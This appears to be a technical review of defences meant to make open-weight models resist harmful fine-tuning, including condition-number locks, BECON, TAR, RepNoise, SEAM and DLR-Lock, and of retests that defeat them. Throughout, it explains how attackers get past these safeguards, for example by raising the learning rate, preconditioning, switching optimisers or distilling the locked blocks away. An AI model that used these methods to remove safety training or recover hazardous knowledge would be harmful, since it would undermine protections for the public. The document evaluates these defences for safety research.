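In a test on house prices, the original task was to predict lot size and the "harmful" one was to predict sale price. Compared with using the raw inputs, immunisation multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 18.9 and the original task's by 0.053. Zheng and colleagues measure success by the ratio of the two, which averaged 356. Only the 18.9-fold increase affects the attacker, and the rest of the ratio comes from making the original task easier. Across 90 pairs of digit-recognition tasks, the average ratio was 70, but the harmful task's condition number rose only 6.3-fold.

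They then tried two deep networks, the convolutional network ResNet18 and a vision transformer (ViT), both pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 and the last transformer block of the ViT. As stand-ins for harmful tasks, they used recognising car models and recognising countries from images. The table compares the immunised networks with the originals.

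| Network and harmful task | Harmful condition number | ImageNet condition number | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 times | 0.70 times | 68.2%, 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 times | 0.40 times | 68.2%, 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 times | 0.32 times | 81.8%, 82.8% |
| ViT, countries | 20.9 times | 0.70 times | 81.8%, 83.2% |

The ViT's higher accuracy probably comes from the extra training on ImageNet, since most of the comparison methods raised accuracy too. On the car task, linear probing by gradient descent learned more slowly from the immunised networks than from any of the others.

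One of the comparison methods, R_ill alone, comes closer to a lock. When Zheng and colleagues used it on the ViT with the country task, the condition number rose 69-fold for the harmful task and 64-fold for ImageNet, while ImageNet accuracy fell by only about one point, to 80.7 per cent. By this measure, gradient descent can find badly conditioned weights in a fairly large network with little loss of accuracy. However, the measure covers only the final classifier, and Zheng and colleagues estimated it from groups of 100 images, which can give at most 100 non-zero curvatures in the ViT's 768 feature directions.

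The increases in the table are also modest. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the condition number, the attacker would need 2.4 to 20.9 times as many. Under the square-root bound for Nesterov's method, the factor would be only about 1.5 to 4.6.

### Preconditioning and other ways round

An attacker who does linear probing with squared error doesn't need gradient descent at all. The best classifier w solves

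H_H w = θᵀX_HᵀY

where Y holds the target outputs. For the ViT's features, this is a system of 768 equations for each output, which a computer solves almost instantly.

If the attacker prefers gradient descent, they can first multiply the features by H_H^(−1/2). All the curvatures then equal 1, and the lock has no effect on the number of steps. This is a form of preconditioning, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a widely used way to reduce a condition number. Their algorithm multiplies the defender's gradients by K_P⁻¹ and K_H⁻¹. Computing H_H for all 16,185 images in the car dataset takes less arithmetic than running the ViT on a single image.

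In the linear theory, the attacker can discard θ and train on the raw inputs, which the definition requires to be better conditioned than the features θ produces. A deep extractor is more useful, so discarding all of it would hurt the attacker, but immunisation changed only the last blocks. An attacker could remove those blocks and train a classifier on the output of the preceding one, or retrain them together with the classifier. Zheng and colleagues tested neither attack, and their definition doesn't cover an attacker who trains the extractor.

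### Adding a plateau

Nguyen and colleagues extend this approach to language models. They argue that a defender must also make the harmful gradients small, so that the released model sits on a plateau where each harmful training step achieves little. Their method, BECON, simulates one short step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the resulting drop in the harmful loss.

Computing the condition number of a language model's full Hessian is impractical. BECON instead splits a batch of harmful examples into several parts and computes a gradient for each. It then enlarges the longest gradient and shrinks the shortest. The squared lengths bound the extreme curvatures of a matrix built from those few gradients, but that matrix is a very rough guide to a Hessian with billions of rows. Enlarging the longest gradient also works against the plateau, which requires small gradients.

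Nguyen and colleagues tested the penalties separately and together on Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, 80 per cent school mathematics problems and 20 per cent harmful, and measured how often it gave harmful answers to malicious prompts. The conditioning terms alone reduced the rate only from 23.9 to 20.1 per cent, while the plateau term alone reduced it to 10.4 per cent and both together to 3.7 per cent. The test represents a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, so the attacker controlled only some of the data and could not adjust the training.

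They also tested relearning on Zephyr-7B, which they had first trained to lose hazardous biological knowledge. Three epochs of relearning raised its accuracy on questions about that knowledge from 26 to 51 per cent without BECON, but accuracy stayed at 26 per cent with it. Increasing the number of relearning examples to 60 raised accuracy to 63 per cent without BECON and 36 per cent with it.

The protection was much weaker when the attacker could choose the learning rate. The next table shows how often the protected Llama model gave harmful answers after five epochs of LoRA training on harmful data alone.

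| Learning rate | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 1.1% |
| 0.00001 | 1.0% |
| 0.00005 | 34.3% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% |
| 0.0005 | 54.8% |
| 0.001 | 54.5% |

Rosati and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that a flatter landscape lets an attacker use a larger learning rate. Attackers could also succeed by training for longer, but this took more compute. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the harmful share was 27.5 per cent after 20 epochs and 50.2 per cent after 50.

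Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. BECON also lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 76.3 to 71.7 per cent. The learning-rate test didn't include an unprotected model, so κ can't be calculated from it. But five epochs at a learning rate of 0.0005 made the protected model about as harmful as it became in any run, including one of 100 epochs.

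## Penalties trained against simulated fine-tuning

BECON simulates one short step of harmful fine-tuning, while other defenses simulate the whole attack. In every round of training, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, measures how well the attack worked, and changes the weights to be released so that the next attack works less well. The penalty therefore measures the attack's success directly instead of relying on a proxy such as curvature. Like BECON, these methods aim for selective resistance.

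### An attack inside the training loop

The objective has two levels:

minimise λ_TR · E[L_TR(a(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here a is a simulated attack that turns the weights θ into fine-tuned weights a(θ), and E is the average over the attacks the defender samples. L_TR is low if the model is still safe after the attack, and L_retain is low if the model is still useful before it. The two λs set the balance between these losses. An inner loop runs the attack and an outer loop updates θ. In the notation of the previous section, the penalty Ω(θ) is minus the average of L_TR(a(θ)).

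The idea goes back to the self-destructing models of Henderson and colleagues. They adapted meta-learning, which normally looks for starting weights that let a model learn many tasks quickly, to look for ones that make it learn the harmful task badly.

A defence of this kind can stop the simulated attack it was trained against but fail against one with more steps or a higher learning rate, as an example with a single weight w shows. Suppose the harmful loss is ½w², the model's useful behaviour doesn't depend on w, and an attack succeeds once w is 1 or less. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies w by 0.9, so a simulated attack of 64 steps multiplies it by about 0.0012. If the defender releases the model with w = 850, the simulated attack ends just above 1 and fails. But a 65th step would succeed, and at a learning rate of 0.5 the attacker needs only ten steps.

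The loss of a real network isn't shaped like a simple bowl, so a defender may find weights that resist better than this. Only tests can show whether those weights also resist attacks outside the simulation.

### One round of TAR

The most prominent method of this kind is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The defender first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, which doesn't itself have to resist fine-tuning. Each round of TAR then goes as follows:

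1. The program draws a batch of harmful text and one or more attacks from a training set of attacks.
2. It fine-tunes a copy of the current model with each attack, for 64 steps in the main experiments.
3. It computes L_TR on each attacked copy, along with the gradient.
4. It computes the gradient of L_retain on harmless text, using the current model. This loss adds the usual prediction error to the squared distance between the model's hidden states and those it had at the start.
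5. It combines the two gradients, takes one step from the current weights, and discards the attacked copies.

The models with protected knowledge went through 750 such rounds. Even one new attack per round would take 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning in total, but Tamirisa and colleagues sample the attacks more efficiently.

The program computes the gradient in step 3 at the attacked weights but applies it to the current weights. An exact calculation would also account for how a small change to the current weights alters the attacked weights. For plain gradient descent, that means multiplying by I − ηH for each of the 64 inner steps, where H is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at that step. TAR replaces this product with the identity matrix, which is called a straight-through estimator. In the one-weight example, this makes the gradient about 850 times too large but leaves its sign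 correct. In a network, it can also change the gradient's direction.

The shortcut saves much memory and computation, but it removes the Hessian from the update, so TAR never calculates how to reshape the loss landscape. It moves the released weights in the direction that would have helped the defender at the end of the attack, and relies on many rounds of this to find weights from which attacks fail.

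The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. Henderson and colleagues had reversed the attacker's loss, so that the defender gained whenever the attacker's prediction error rose. Tamirisa and colleagues found two problems with this. The prediction error has no upper limit, so raising it can make training diverge. The model also learned to make the error rise sharply during the first few inner steps, after which the attacker still reached a low loss.

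For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead rewards high entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions, and it reaches a maximum when every possible next token is equally likely. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the 64-step path. For refusals, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

### What the developers of TAR measured

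Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks in each area. The attacks varied the optimiser, the number of steps, the learning rate and its schedule, the data, the batch size, and whether the attacker trained all the weights or only an adapter. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP questions, where guessing scores 25. It also includes RMU, an unlearning method that doesn't simulate attacks.

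| Area | No defence | RMU, average after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | TAR, after the most successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 68 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 38 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 36 |

On average, TAR did far better than RMU. In biosecurity, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30 per cent or below. The other eight raised it above 40 per cent, and one of them raised it to 68 per cent, close to the undefended model's score. κ measures the best attack rather than the average. By that standard, the biosecurity model had already failed in its developers' own tests, while the chemical and cybersecurity models held up better.

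The protection also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the protected area by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 for RMU. As with the hidden masks, some of the resistance may come from the model being weaker.

Results for refusals were more modest. After five fine-tuning attacks, the model with TAR complied with an average of 63.9 per cent of harmful requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model. The TAR model's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

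The claims changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version with the same title, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported, based on 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps, that adversaries couldn't remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps, but acknowledged that TAR did not withstand the two attacks that trained adapters. In the conference version, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds", used a default attack of 500 steps, and reported that resistance also varies for learning rates outside the range used in training.

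### Noise and self-destruction

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues published RepNoise in 2024. It trains the model until its internal representations of harmful text look like random noise, without simulating an attack. The theory is that later layers can't learn to continue a text if they receive no usable information about it. The preprint's title described the method as one that "effectively prevents" harmful fine-tuning, while the conference title calls it "a defence mechanism".

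A model's hidden states can look random and still carry information, just as an encrypted message looks random but can be read in full with the key. The states still depend on the input text, so further training may find a pattern that the defender's measure of randomness missed. The attacker can also retrain the layers that produce the noise.

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models* by Wang, Zhu and Wang, tries to make harmful training ruin the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe its central loss as the cosine similarity between two gradients:

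L_SD = (g_h · g_b) / (‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖)

Here g_h is the gradient of the loss on harmful text and g_b the gradient on harmless text. Minimising L_SD turns the two gradients in opposite directions. One step of harmful fine-tuning with learning rate η then changes the harmless loss by roughly

−η ‖g_h‖ ‖g_b‖ L_SD

which is an increase when L_SD is negative. SEAM adds a term that raises the prediction error on harmful text and another that trains the model to refuse. The aim is that anyone who optimises for harm degrades the model's general performance at the same time.

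The cosine ignores the lengths of the gradients. If the model already performs as well as it can on harmless text, g_b is zero, and a small harmful step does no damage to that performance to first order, whatever the angle between the gradients at nearby points. The defence therefore depends on leaving the model somewhat below its best performance on harmless text, or on damage that builds up over many steps.

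The two gradients would also have to be exactly opposite to prevent training from lowering both losses. Suppose each has length 1, their cosine is −0.9 and the learning rate is 0.01. A step on harmful text alone lowers the harmful loss by 0.01 and raises the harmless loss by 0.009. A step using the sum of the two gradients lowers both by 0.001. An attacker who mixes in ordinary data would therefore progress more slowly but avoid destroying the model. This calculation holds only near the released weights, and an experiment would be needed to measure the effect over a full training run.

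### Retests with ordinary changes

The first major retest was *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Qi, Wei and colleagues. They changed ordinary training and evaluation choices and argued that developers hadn't tested their defences thoroughly enough. Rosati and colleagues adopted some of the paper's recommendations, such as shuffling the training data differently for each random seed.

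They also varied the learning rate. They ran the relearning test from the SpecDef experiments, with the same 60 per cent mark and 510-step limit, on protected models that other researchers had trained and published. ELM and GradDiff, like RMU, are unlearning methods that don't simulate attacks.

| Model | Accuracy before | At the lowest learning rate | At the four higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|
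| Llama, no defence | 48.2% | 93 steps | 10 to 30 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 steps | 20 to 33 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 23 to 40 steps |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | 44.4% after 510 steps | 50 to 223 steps |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | 46.8% after 510 steps | 30 to 40 steps |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 66 to 126 steps |

At the lowest rate TAR held almost perfectly, better than any other method in the table. At every higher rate its protection was gone within about 130 steps. The fastest run on TAR took 66 steps and the fastest on the unprotected model took 10, which suggests a κ of at most about 7 for this task. Part of that factor probably comes from the unlearning, because plain GradDiff needed at least 50 steps. (GradDiff's average of 223 steps most likely includes one run that reached the limit without succeeding.)

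For harmful requests, Rosati and colleagues used the models that the developers of TAR and RepNoise had released. The next table shows how many steps it took to pass 60 per cent harmful answers.

| Learning rate | Llama, no defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 293 | 10% harmful after 2,597 | 58% harmful after 2,597 |
| Second | 96 | 216 | 103 |
| Third | 76 | 143 | 76 |
| Fourth | 63 | 130 | 76 |
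| Highest | 40 | 63 | 46 |

TAR made hardly any difference except at the lowest rate. Comparing the fastest runs gives a ratio of about 1.2 for TAR and 1.6 for RepNoise. These ratios are rough because the program checked the models only every ten steps.

The same pattern appears in image generators. IMMA, a 2024 method by Zheng and Yeh, uses two loops to protect them, and it partly worked when the attack resembled the one its developers had in mind. When Rosati and colleagues trained a protected generator to recover Van Gogh's style, IMMA reduced the similarity to the target by 52 to 61 per cent at the three lower learning rates but gave no clear protection at the two higher ones. In a separate test that followed IMMA's own protocol, a detector found 128 instances of nudity after the attack with IMMA and 311 without it.

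Deep Ignorance is a model whose developers removed hazardous text from the pretraining data but gave it no special training. In the relearning test at the highest learning rate, it took 126 steps to pass the 60 per cent mark, compared with 66 for TAR, although it has a different base model and started from 40.8 per cent. At the next lower rate, it stayed below the mark for all 510 steps, but passed it in about 200 when Rosati and colleagues averaged each gradient over more examples.

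### Why small learning rates fail

Several of these defences seem to leave the model on a plateau for harmful data, as BECON does deliberately. In a test by Tamirisa and colleagues, the attacker's loss on TAR stopped falling after 200 steps and stayed above 7 for all 1,000, while an attack on a model with an ordinary unlearning method succeeded in under 20. Rosati and colleagues found that when RepNoise and GradDiff resisted an attack, the gradients had become very small and the loss no longer changed.

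Adam doesn't shorten its steps on a loss plateau, but each step there lowers the loss very little. An attacker with a small learning rate can use all the allotted steps without leaving the plateau, while a larger rate may move the model off it in the same number of steps. A small learning rate only slows fine-tuning of the unprotected model, so testing at that rate alone makes the defence look much stronger than it is.

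To test this explanation, Rosati and colleagues made the plateau steeper by applying a mild version of SpecDef, too weak to lock the models, to the protected models. They then repeated the relearning at a learning rate where the defences had held for 510 steps. RepNoise failed after 26 steps, RMU after 23 and GradDiff after 196. This fits their view that the earlier defences work by aligning with flat directions, and suggests that the alignment is fragile.

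The evidence is weaker for TAR. In the same test its average accuracy rose from 30 to only 51 per cent, and at least one run diverged. Among optimisers that estimate curvature, Sophia relearned the material on TAR in 86 steps, but every run with AdaHessian diverged and Muon never got above about 30 per cent. Sophia and AdaHessian both defeated RepNoise in 30 to 65 steps. So TAR may do something besides flattening the loss, though an attacker needs only one optimiser that works.

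Rosati and colleagues also considered whether the defences work by making gradients noisy, as some defences against adversarial examples do. If so, averaging gradients over more data should have helped the attacker. This made little difference for most methods, with Deep Ignorance as the exception.

### Sampled attacks and chosen attacks

A more basic problem is the objective itself. The defender minimises an average over attacks drawn from a training set, but the attacker can choose any attack within the budget. A defence can therefore score very well on average while leaving a few attacks almost as effective as before, as TAR's biosecurity results show.

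A defender could train against the worst-case attack instead of the average over attacks, but would then have to find the strongest attack in every round. Tamirisa and colleagues list seven things an attacker can vary. With just three options for each, there are 2,187 combinations, not counting different data orders or attack methods nobody has thought of. Testing each combination takes a fine-tuning run.

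The tests have the same problem. Tamirisa and colleagues report that they added some of their attacks after finding that these broke intermediate versions of TAR. That is good practice during development, but it means the final list includes attacks the developers had already worked to withstand. New attacks from an independent group are a harder test, and most of the damage to TAR's reputation came from changing the learning rate, one of the first settings people adjust when training goes badly.

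None of this shows that the search is hopeless. TAR found weights from which most attacks in its own test failed, although Sakamoto and colleagues argue that gradient descent can't find weights that resist gradient descent. But it didn't find weights that hold up when the attacker is free to choose any attack.

### What defenders can answer

The obvious response is to simulate more attacks or longer ones. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest that future work could easily fix TAR's weaknesses, and they show that a defender can patch particular ones by training against them. In the earlier version, they found that more inner steps made the attacker's plateau higher and longer. But every added attack requires more computation and may further reduce the model's general ability. Kuo and colleagues used only 4 to 16 inner steps when they trained their own TAR models for refusals, to balance refusals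 of harmless requests against compliance with harmful ones.

Patching also works less well for open weights than for ordinary software, because the developer can't update copies that attackers already have. A patch protects the next release, but anyone who has found a way round the current release's protection can keep using that method on their copy.

Defenders might instead combine methods. Rosati and colleagues found that, with SpecDef added, TAR models diverged at smaller stretches than ordinary Llama. However, an attacker who knows how SpecDef works would first remove its extra layers by multiplying them out, leaving only TAR to overcome.

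In the relearning test, the defence increased the number of training steps an attacker needs by a factor of up to about 7, from ten steps to 66. At six questions per step, 66 steps take only about 400 questions, so the increase hardly matters. It might be worth having if the original attack took months. A lock on training also doesn't restrict what people can get out of a model without training it, and Kuo and colleagues obtained harmful answers from models with TAR and SEAM that way.

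The remaining argument for these defences is that they could help prevent accidents. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data isn't searching for an attack that works, so the gap between the attacks sampled in training and those an attacker would choose matters less. Several of these defences also still allow fine-tuning for unrelated purposes, which gives them an advantage over SpecDef here. Tamirisa and colleagues add that American tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a safeguard anyone can easily remove may not be enough.

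But the learning rates that defeated TAR are ordinary, and a careless user could choose them as easily as an attacker. The tests on harmful requests also used purely harmful data, which isn't how accidents happen. To support the argument, someone would have to fine-tune protected and unprotected models on realistic harmless data, at the usual settings, and compare how much safety each loses.

Independent tests are still scarce. In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues could find only two published defences against harmful fine-tuning, TAR and RepNoise, whose developers had released a language model that others could test. They left out SEAM partly because it had no such model, and noted that the SEAM paper's results, like those in similar papers, already show that harmful fine-tuning can defeat it. In mid-2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* also found no public evidence that the leading developers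 of ordinary open-weight models were thoroughly evaluating what their models can do once someone removes the safeguards.

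## DLR-Lock, a lock that makes gradients expensive to compute

Sakamoto and colleagues designed DLR-Lock to make each training step take more memory and time, whereas most of the locks so far are meant to make each step achieve less. DLR-Lock relies on a difference between running a network and training it that doesn't depend on the shape of the loss landscape.

### Why training needs more memory than running

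Suppose a network squares its input three times, turning 2 into 4, then 16, then 256. A program that only runs the network can discard each number once it has computed the next. To differentiate the result, a program must multiply the slopes of the three steps. Each slope is twice the step's input, so the product is 4 × 8 × 32 = 1,024. This calculation uses 2, 4 and 16 again, so the program must either store these intermediate values, called activations, or recompute them.

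The number of activations grows with the number of steps in a row, even if the number of weights stays the same. DLR-Lock therefore replaces every feed-forward block with a deep low-rank residual network (DLR-Net), a long chain of thin layers with about as many weights in total as the block had. Layer i computes

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(Vᵢ RMSNorm(hᵢ))

Here h is a vector of d numbers, and RMSNorm rescales it to a standard size. The matrix Vᵢ reduces it to r numbers, σ is the SiLU activation, and Uᵢ expands the result back to d numbers. The learned number αᵢ starts at zero, so a new layer initially does nothing.

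Each thin layer has about 2dr weights. The SwiGLU block that these layers replace has 3d·d_ff, where d_ff is the block's inner width. Matching the totals takes about L = 3d_ff/(2r) layers. With d = 1,024, d_ff = 3,072 and r = 32, L is 144, or 141 if the weights inside RMSNorm are counted too. A model with 28 blocks then contains nearly 4,000 thin layers, one after another.

### The memory argument

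In full training, each thin layer stores 3d + 2r numbers per token, which is 3,136 in this example. The whole chain stores about 442,000, which is about 31 times the roughly 14,000 stored by an ordinary SwiGLU block of the same width. This ratio is close to d/r = 32.

Sakamoto and colleagues turn this into a statement about κ, the attacker's cost ratio. They assume that the attacker keeps every activation and trains on as many tokens as before, and that a GPU works faster in proportion to the number of tokens B that fit in its memory. The GPU-hours for T tokens are then proportional to T/B. If f is the original model, g the locked one and a the memory that attention needs per token and block, then, up to constant factors,

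κ ≳ B_f/B_g ≳ (a + dL)/(a + d_ff)

Since L is proportional to d_ff/r, this becomes

κ = Ω(d/r)

as long as a isn't much larger than d_ff. Ω is the growth-rate symbol here, not the penalty from earlier sections. It means that κ grows at least in proportion to d/r, without giving the constant. In the example, the fraction is 47 if attention needs no memory and 24 if a equals d_ff.

The proof covers only an attacker who stores everything, so this is not a lower bound on κ. Once a GPU is fully used, a larger batch also stops increasing its throughput.

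The standard way to avoid storing every activation is gradient checkpointing, which keeps a few and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Recomputing each one once raises the arithmetic from about six operations per weight and token to eight, a factor of 4/3. Without checkpointing, the unlocked 0.6-billion-parameter (0.6B) model needed 37.6 gigabytes, and the locked model ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. With checkpointing, training peaked at 31.8 gigabytes.

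The layer formula may allow an even smaller memory overhead. A program that has hᵢ₊₁ and the r numbers in the narrow part of layer i can recover hᵢ by subtraction, apart from rounding, so it doesn't have to store all d numbers in hᵢ. Memory is therefore a weak obstacle. Time is a stronger one, because the thin layers have to run in order and their small matrix multiplications use a GPU inefficiently.

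### Building the lock

The defender trains the new blocks in two phases. In the first, each DLR-Net learns separately to imitate the block it replaces, using hidden states from the original model. The target is the block's output plus its input. The loss is the squared error relative to the size of the target, and training runs for 500,000 steps by default.

Small errors in the blocks add up. After this phase, the locked Qwen3-0.6B had a perplexity of 182 on WikiText-103, compared with 21.5 for the original. In the second phase, the defender therefore trains all the DLR-Nets together to match the original model's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely next tokens, keeping the attention weights and embeddings fixed. The perplexity was 23.4 after 100,000 steps and matched the original's with 300,000.

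In the second phase, the defender has to differentiate the locked model just as an attacker would, but only once. The new blocks only need to produce the right outputs, whereas trained barriers also need to have bad derivatives.

### Fine-tuning at 0.6B and 1.7B

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the original and locked Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText-103 for 5,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, using four learning rates and three seeds. The locked model improved more slowly and levelled off at a loss of about 2.50, compared with 2.34 for the original. It diverged at the highest learning rate, 0.0001.

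The original model reached the locked model's best loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens. Multiplying by 4/3 to account for recomputing activations gives a compute ratio of 6.4, which the paper calls a floor. Better software can't lower this ratio, but a better training recipe might. An attacker could also avoid the recomputation by splitting each batch into smaller pieces, which would lower the ratio to 4.8 but probably use the GPU less efficiently.

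The ratio was 109 in unoptimised wall-clock time. This overstates the slowdown a competent attacker would face, as the times for a single batch show.

| | Original | Locked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, unoptimised | 60 ms | 694 ms | 11.6 |
| Full training step, unoptimised | 221 ms | 5,330 ms | 24.1 |
| Forward pass, optimised | 53 ms | 105 ms | 1.98 |
| Full training step, optimised | 190 ms | 998 ms | 5.26 |

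Much of the unoptimised time goes into launching thousands of tiny operations one by one. A standard compiler bundles them, which reduces the slowdown per step from 24.1 times to 5.26 times. Combined with the 4.8-fold difference in tokens, this suggests a total slowdown of about 25 times instead of 109. At the optimised speeds, 5,000 steps take 16 minutes on the original model and 83 minutes on the locked one.

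The optimised forward pass uses a custom program that keeps the hidden state on the chip from layer to layer. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that no such program could speed up the backward pass as much, because the backward pass has to write each layer's activations to memory and read them back. An attacker could still write a better backward pass than the compiler's, so 25 isn't a lower bound either.

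On Qwen3-1.7B, the original model needed 10.0 times fewer tokens to match the locked model's best loss. The locked model needed at least 13.3 times as much computation to reach that loss, and 189 times as much time in an unoptimised implementation. But the instability at high learning rates did not persist. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the loss spiked in one run and then recovered, and this was the locked model's best rate. It was also the highest rate tested, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap.

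### Other tasks and larger models

They also pretrained their own models at three sizes, locked them and fine-tuned them on six kinds of data. The table shows how many times more tokens the locked model needed than the original to reach the locked model's best loss. For SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, the table compares the steps needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy.

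| Data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | Unoptimised time ratio at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, encyclopedia text | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Alpaca, instructions | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| BeaverTails, harmful answers | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| OpenMathReasoning, mathematics | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| StarCoderData, program code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| SST-2, film reviews | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 14.7 |

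(The time ratios for Alpaca and BeaverTails compare the points where each model reached its own lowest loss.)

The gaps are smaller than on Qwen3, and on Alpaca and BeaverTails they shrink as the models grow. On film reviews the lock didn't increase the number of steps. Sakamoto and colleagues had expected the least resistance there, because a pretrained model already separates good reviews from bad ones and may only need to adjust its last layer. But κ has to hold for every task, so the easiest task limits it. On that task the lock only adds time per step, and how much depends on the attacker's software.

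The BeaverTails result is the most relevant to misuse. The original 8B model needed about half as many tokens as the locked model to reach the locked model's best loss on harmful answers. Even if the unoptimised time ratio of 16.9 applied in practice, an attack that takes an hour on the original would take less than a day on the locked model. The test measured loss on harmful text, not how harmful the model's own answers became.

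A further experiment separates the lock's two effects, slower training steps and less learning per token. Sakamoto and colleagues locked the 1.7B model with chains of 142 layers, 71 and so on down to two, and with one wide layer as a control. The longer chains took more time per step, but all eight versions levelled off at nearly the same loss, which was higher than the original model's. Depth therefore doesn't explain why the locked model learns less from each token, although Sakamoto and colleagues elsewhere attribute the locking to depth.

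They attribute the gap to a mismatch between the new blocks and the rest of the network. The gap might also come from the retraining itself, since the new blocks started from random weights and the second phase used only 0.82 billion tokens, compared with 140 billion in pretraining. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary SwiGLU block relearned in the same way, which would help distinguish these explanations.

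### What the lock does to ordinary users

The Qwen3 models lost much of their knowledge when locked. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent at 0.6B, from 55.4 to 48.5 at 1.7B, and from 73.0 to 58.1 at 8B. Random guessing scores 25 per cent, so the 8B model lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. The locked 8B model scored 2.7 points more than the unlocked 1.7B model, though it kept a clearer lead on other tests, such as commonsense reasoning.

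Sakamoto and colleagues give two reasons. Qwen3's developer pretrained it on private data, so the researchers had to lock it using a different collection of web text. They also used the same number of distillation tokens for every model size, so the 8B model got the fewest per parameter. A developer locking its own model could use the original data and distil for longer.

Their own models offer a test of the first explanation, because they were pretrained and locked on the same data. On three benchmarks where these models clearly beat guessing, locking lowered scores by at most 1.7 points. But on MMLU they scored about 25 per cent before locking, the level expected from guessing, so the benchmark could not show whether locking removed knowledge. The 8B model also had a worse perplexity on the pretraining text than the 1.7B one, 11.29 against 9.92, which makes it a poor stand-in for a strong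 8B model. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a capable model can keep its MMLU score under this lock.

The lock also slows down ordinary use. The new blocks do no more arithmetic than the old ones, but their thin layers must run one after another. With the custom program, a single block takes about two to five times as long as before. In the full 8B model, reading a prompt takes 5.91 times as long as on the original for 128 tokens, 3.46 times for 1,024 tokens and 1.21 times for 32,768 tokens. The slowdown shrinks because attention takes up a growing share of the time on longer texts.

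These figures cover only reading the prompt. Models usually write answers one token at a time, which gives the GPU little to do in parallel, so the slowdown during generation could be closer to the figures for short prompts. All the timings come from one type of data-centre GPU, the H100, and people who run open-weight models on other hardware would need their own optimised software. A defender can reduce the delay by choosing shorter chains, but this also speeds up the attacker's training steps.

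### Freezing the blocks or adding adapters

If an attacker freezes the DLR-Nets and trains only the attention layers, a standard program still stores d + r numbers per thin layer, about a third of what full training needs. It has to store them because the gradient passes back through every frozen block to reach the earlier layers, and the derivative of RMSNorm depends on its input.

The attacker can also stop the gradient from entering the DLR-Nets. This avoids the computationally heavy backward pass, but earlier layers then get a gradient that leaves out the DLR-Nets' contribution. Sakamoto and colleagues expect this to degrade training but report no experiment testing it.

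They tested LoRA adapters of rank 16 on the attention matrices of the locked Qwen3-0.6B, with every original weight frozen. The lowest loss over five learning rates was 2.64, worse than full fine-tuning of either the locked model (2.50) or the original (2.34). Some of this gap probably comes from LoRA itself, but the test didn't include adapters on the unlocked model, which would have shown how much. Each LoRA step was faster than a full fine-tuning step on the locked model but far slower than one on the original.

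Adapters saved little memory because activations take up most of it. At the batch size used in the main test, the frozen DLR-Nets alone needed about 70 gigabytes, and every run without checkpointing failed on the 80-gigabyte GPU. The attacker could also put adapters on the thin matrices, but with r = 32, a rank-16 adapter has about half as many weights as the matrix it adapts.

### Distilling back to ordinary blocks

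The most serious attack runs the defender's procedure in reverse. The attacker copies all the weights outside the DLR-Nets, replaces each DLR-Net with a new SwiGLU block, and trains the new blocks to imitate the locked model. The attacker only has to run the locked model, not differentiate it, and the defender has made running it as fast as possible for all users.

On Qwen3-0.6B, Sakamoto and colleagues tried many combinations of block-by-block regression and whole-model distillation. Of the combinations that reached the lowest range of perplexity, the one that needed the least computation used 50,000 regression steps and 300,000 distillation steps. It took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, about 50 times as many as one fine-tuning run on the original model. Locking the model took 6.3 × 10¹⁸. Both counts leave out the work of running the model being imitated.

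An attacker with a single task has no reason to do this when fine-tuning the locked model directly takes less compute. But the attacker can share the recovered model, as with other locks that can be removed entirely. If it is used for a hundred fine-tuning runs, the average compute per run, including the recovery, is only about 1.5 times that of fine-tuning an unlocked model.

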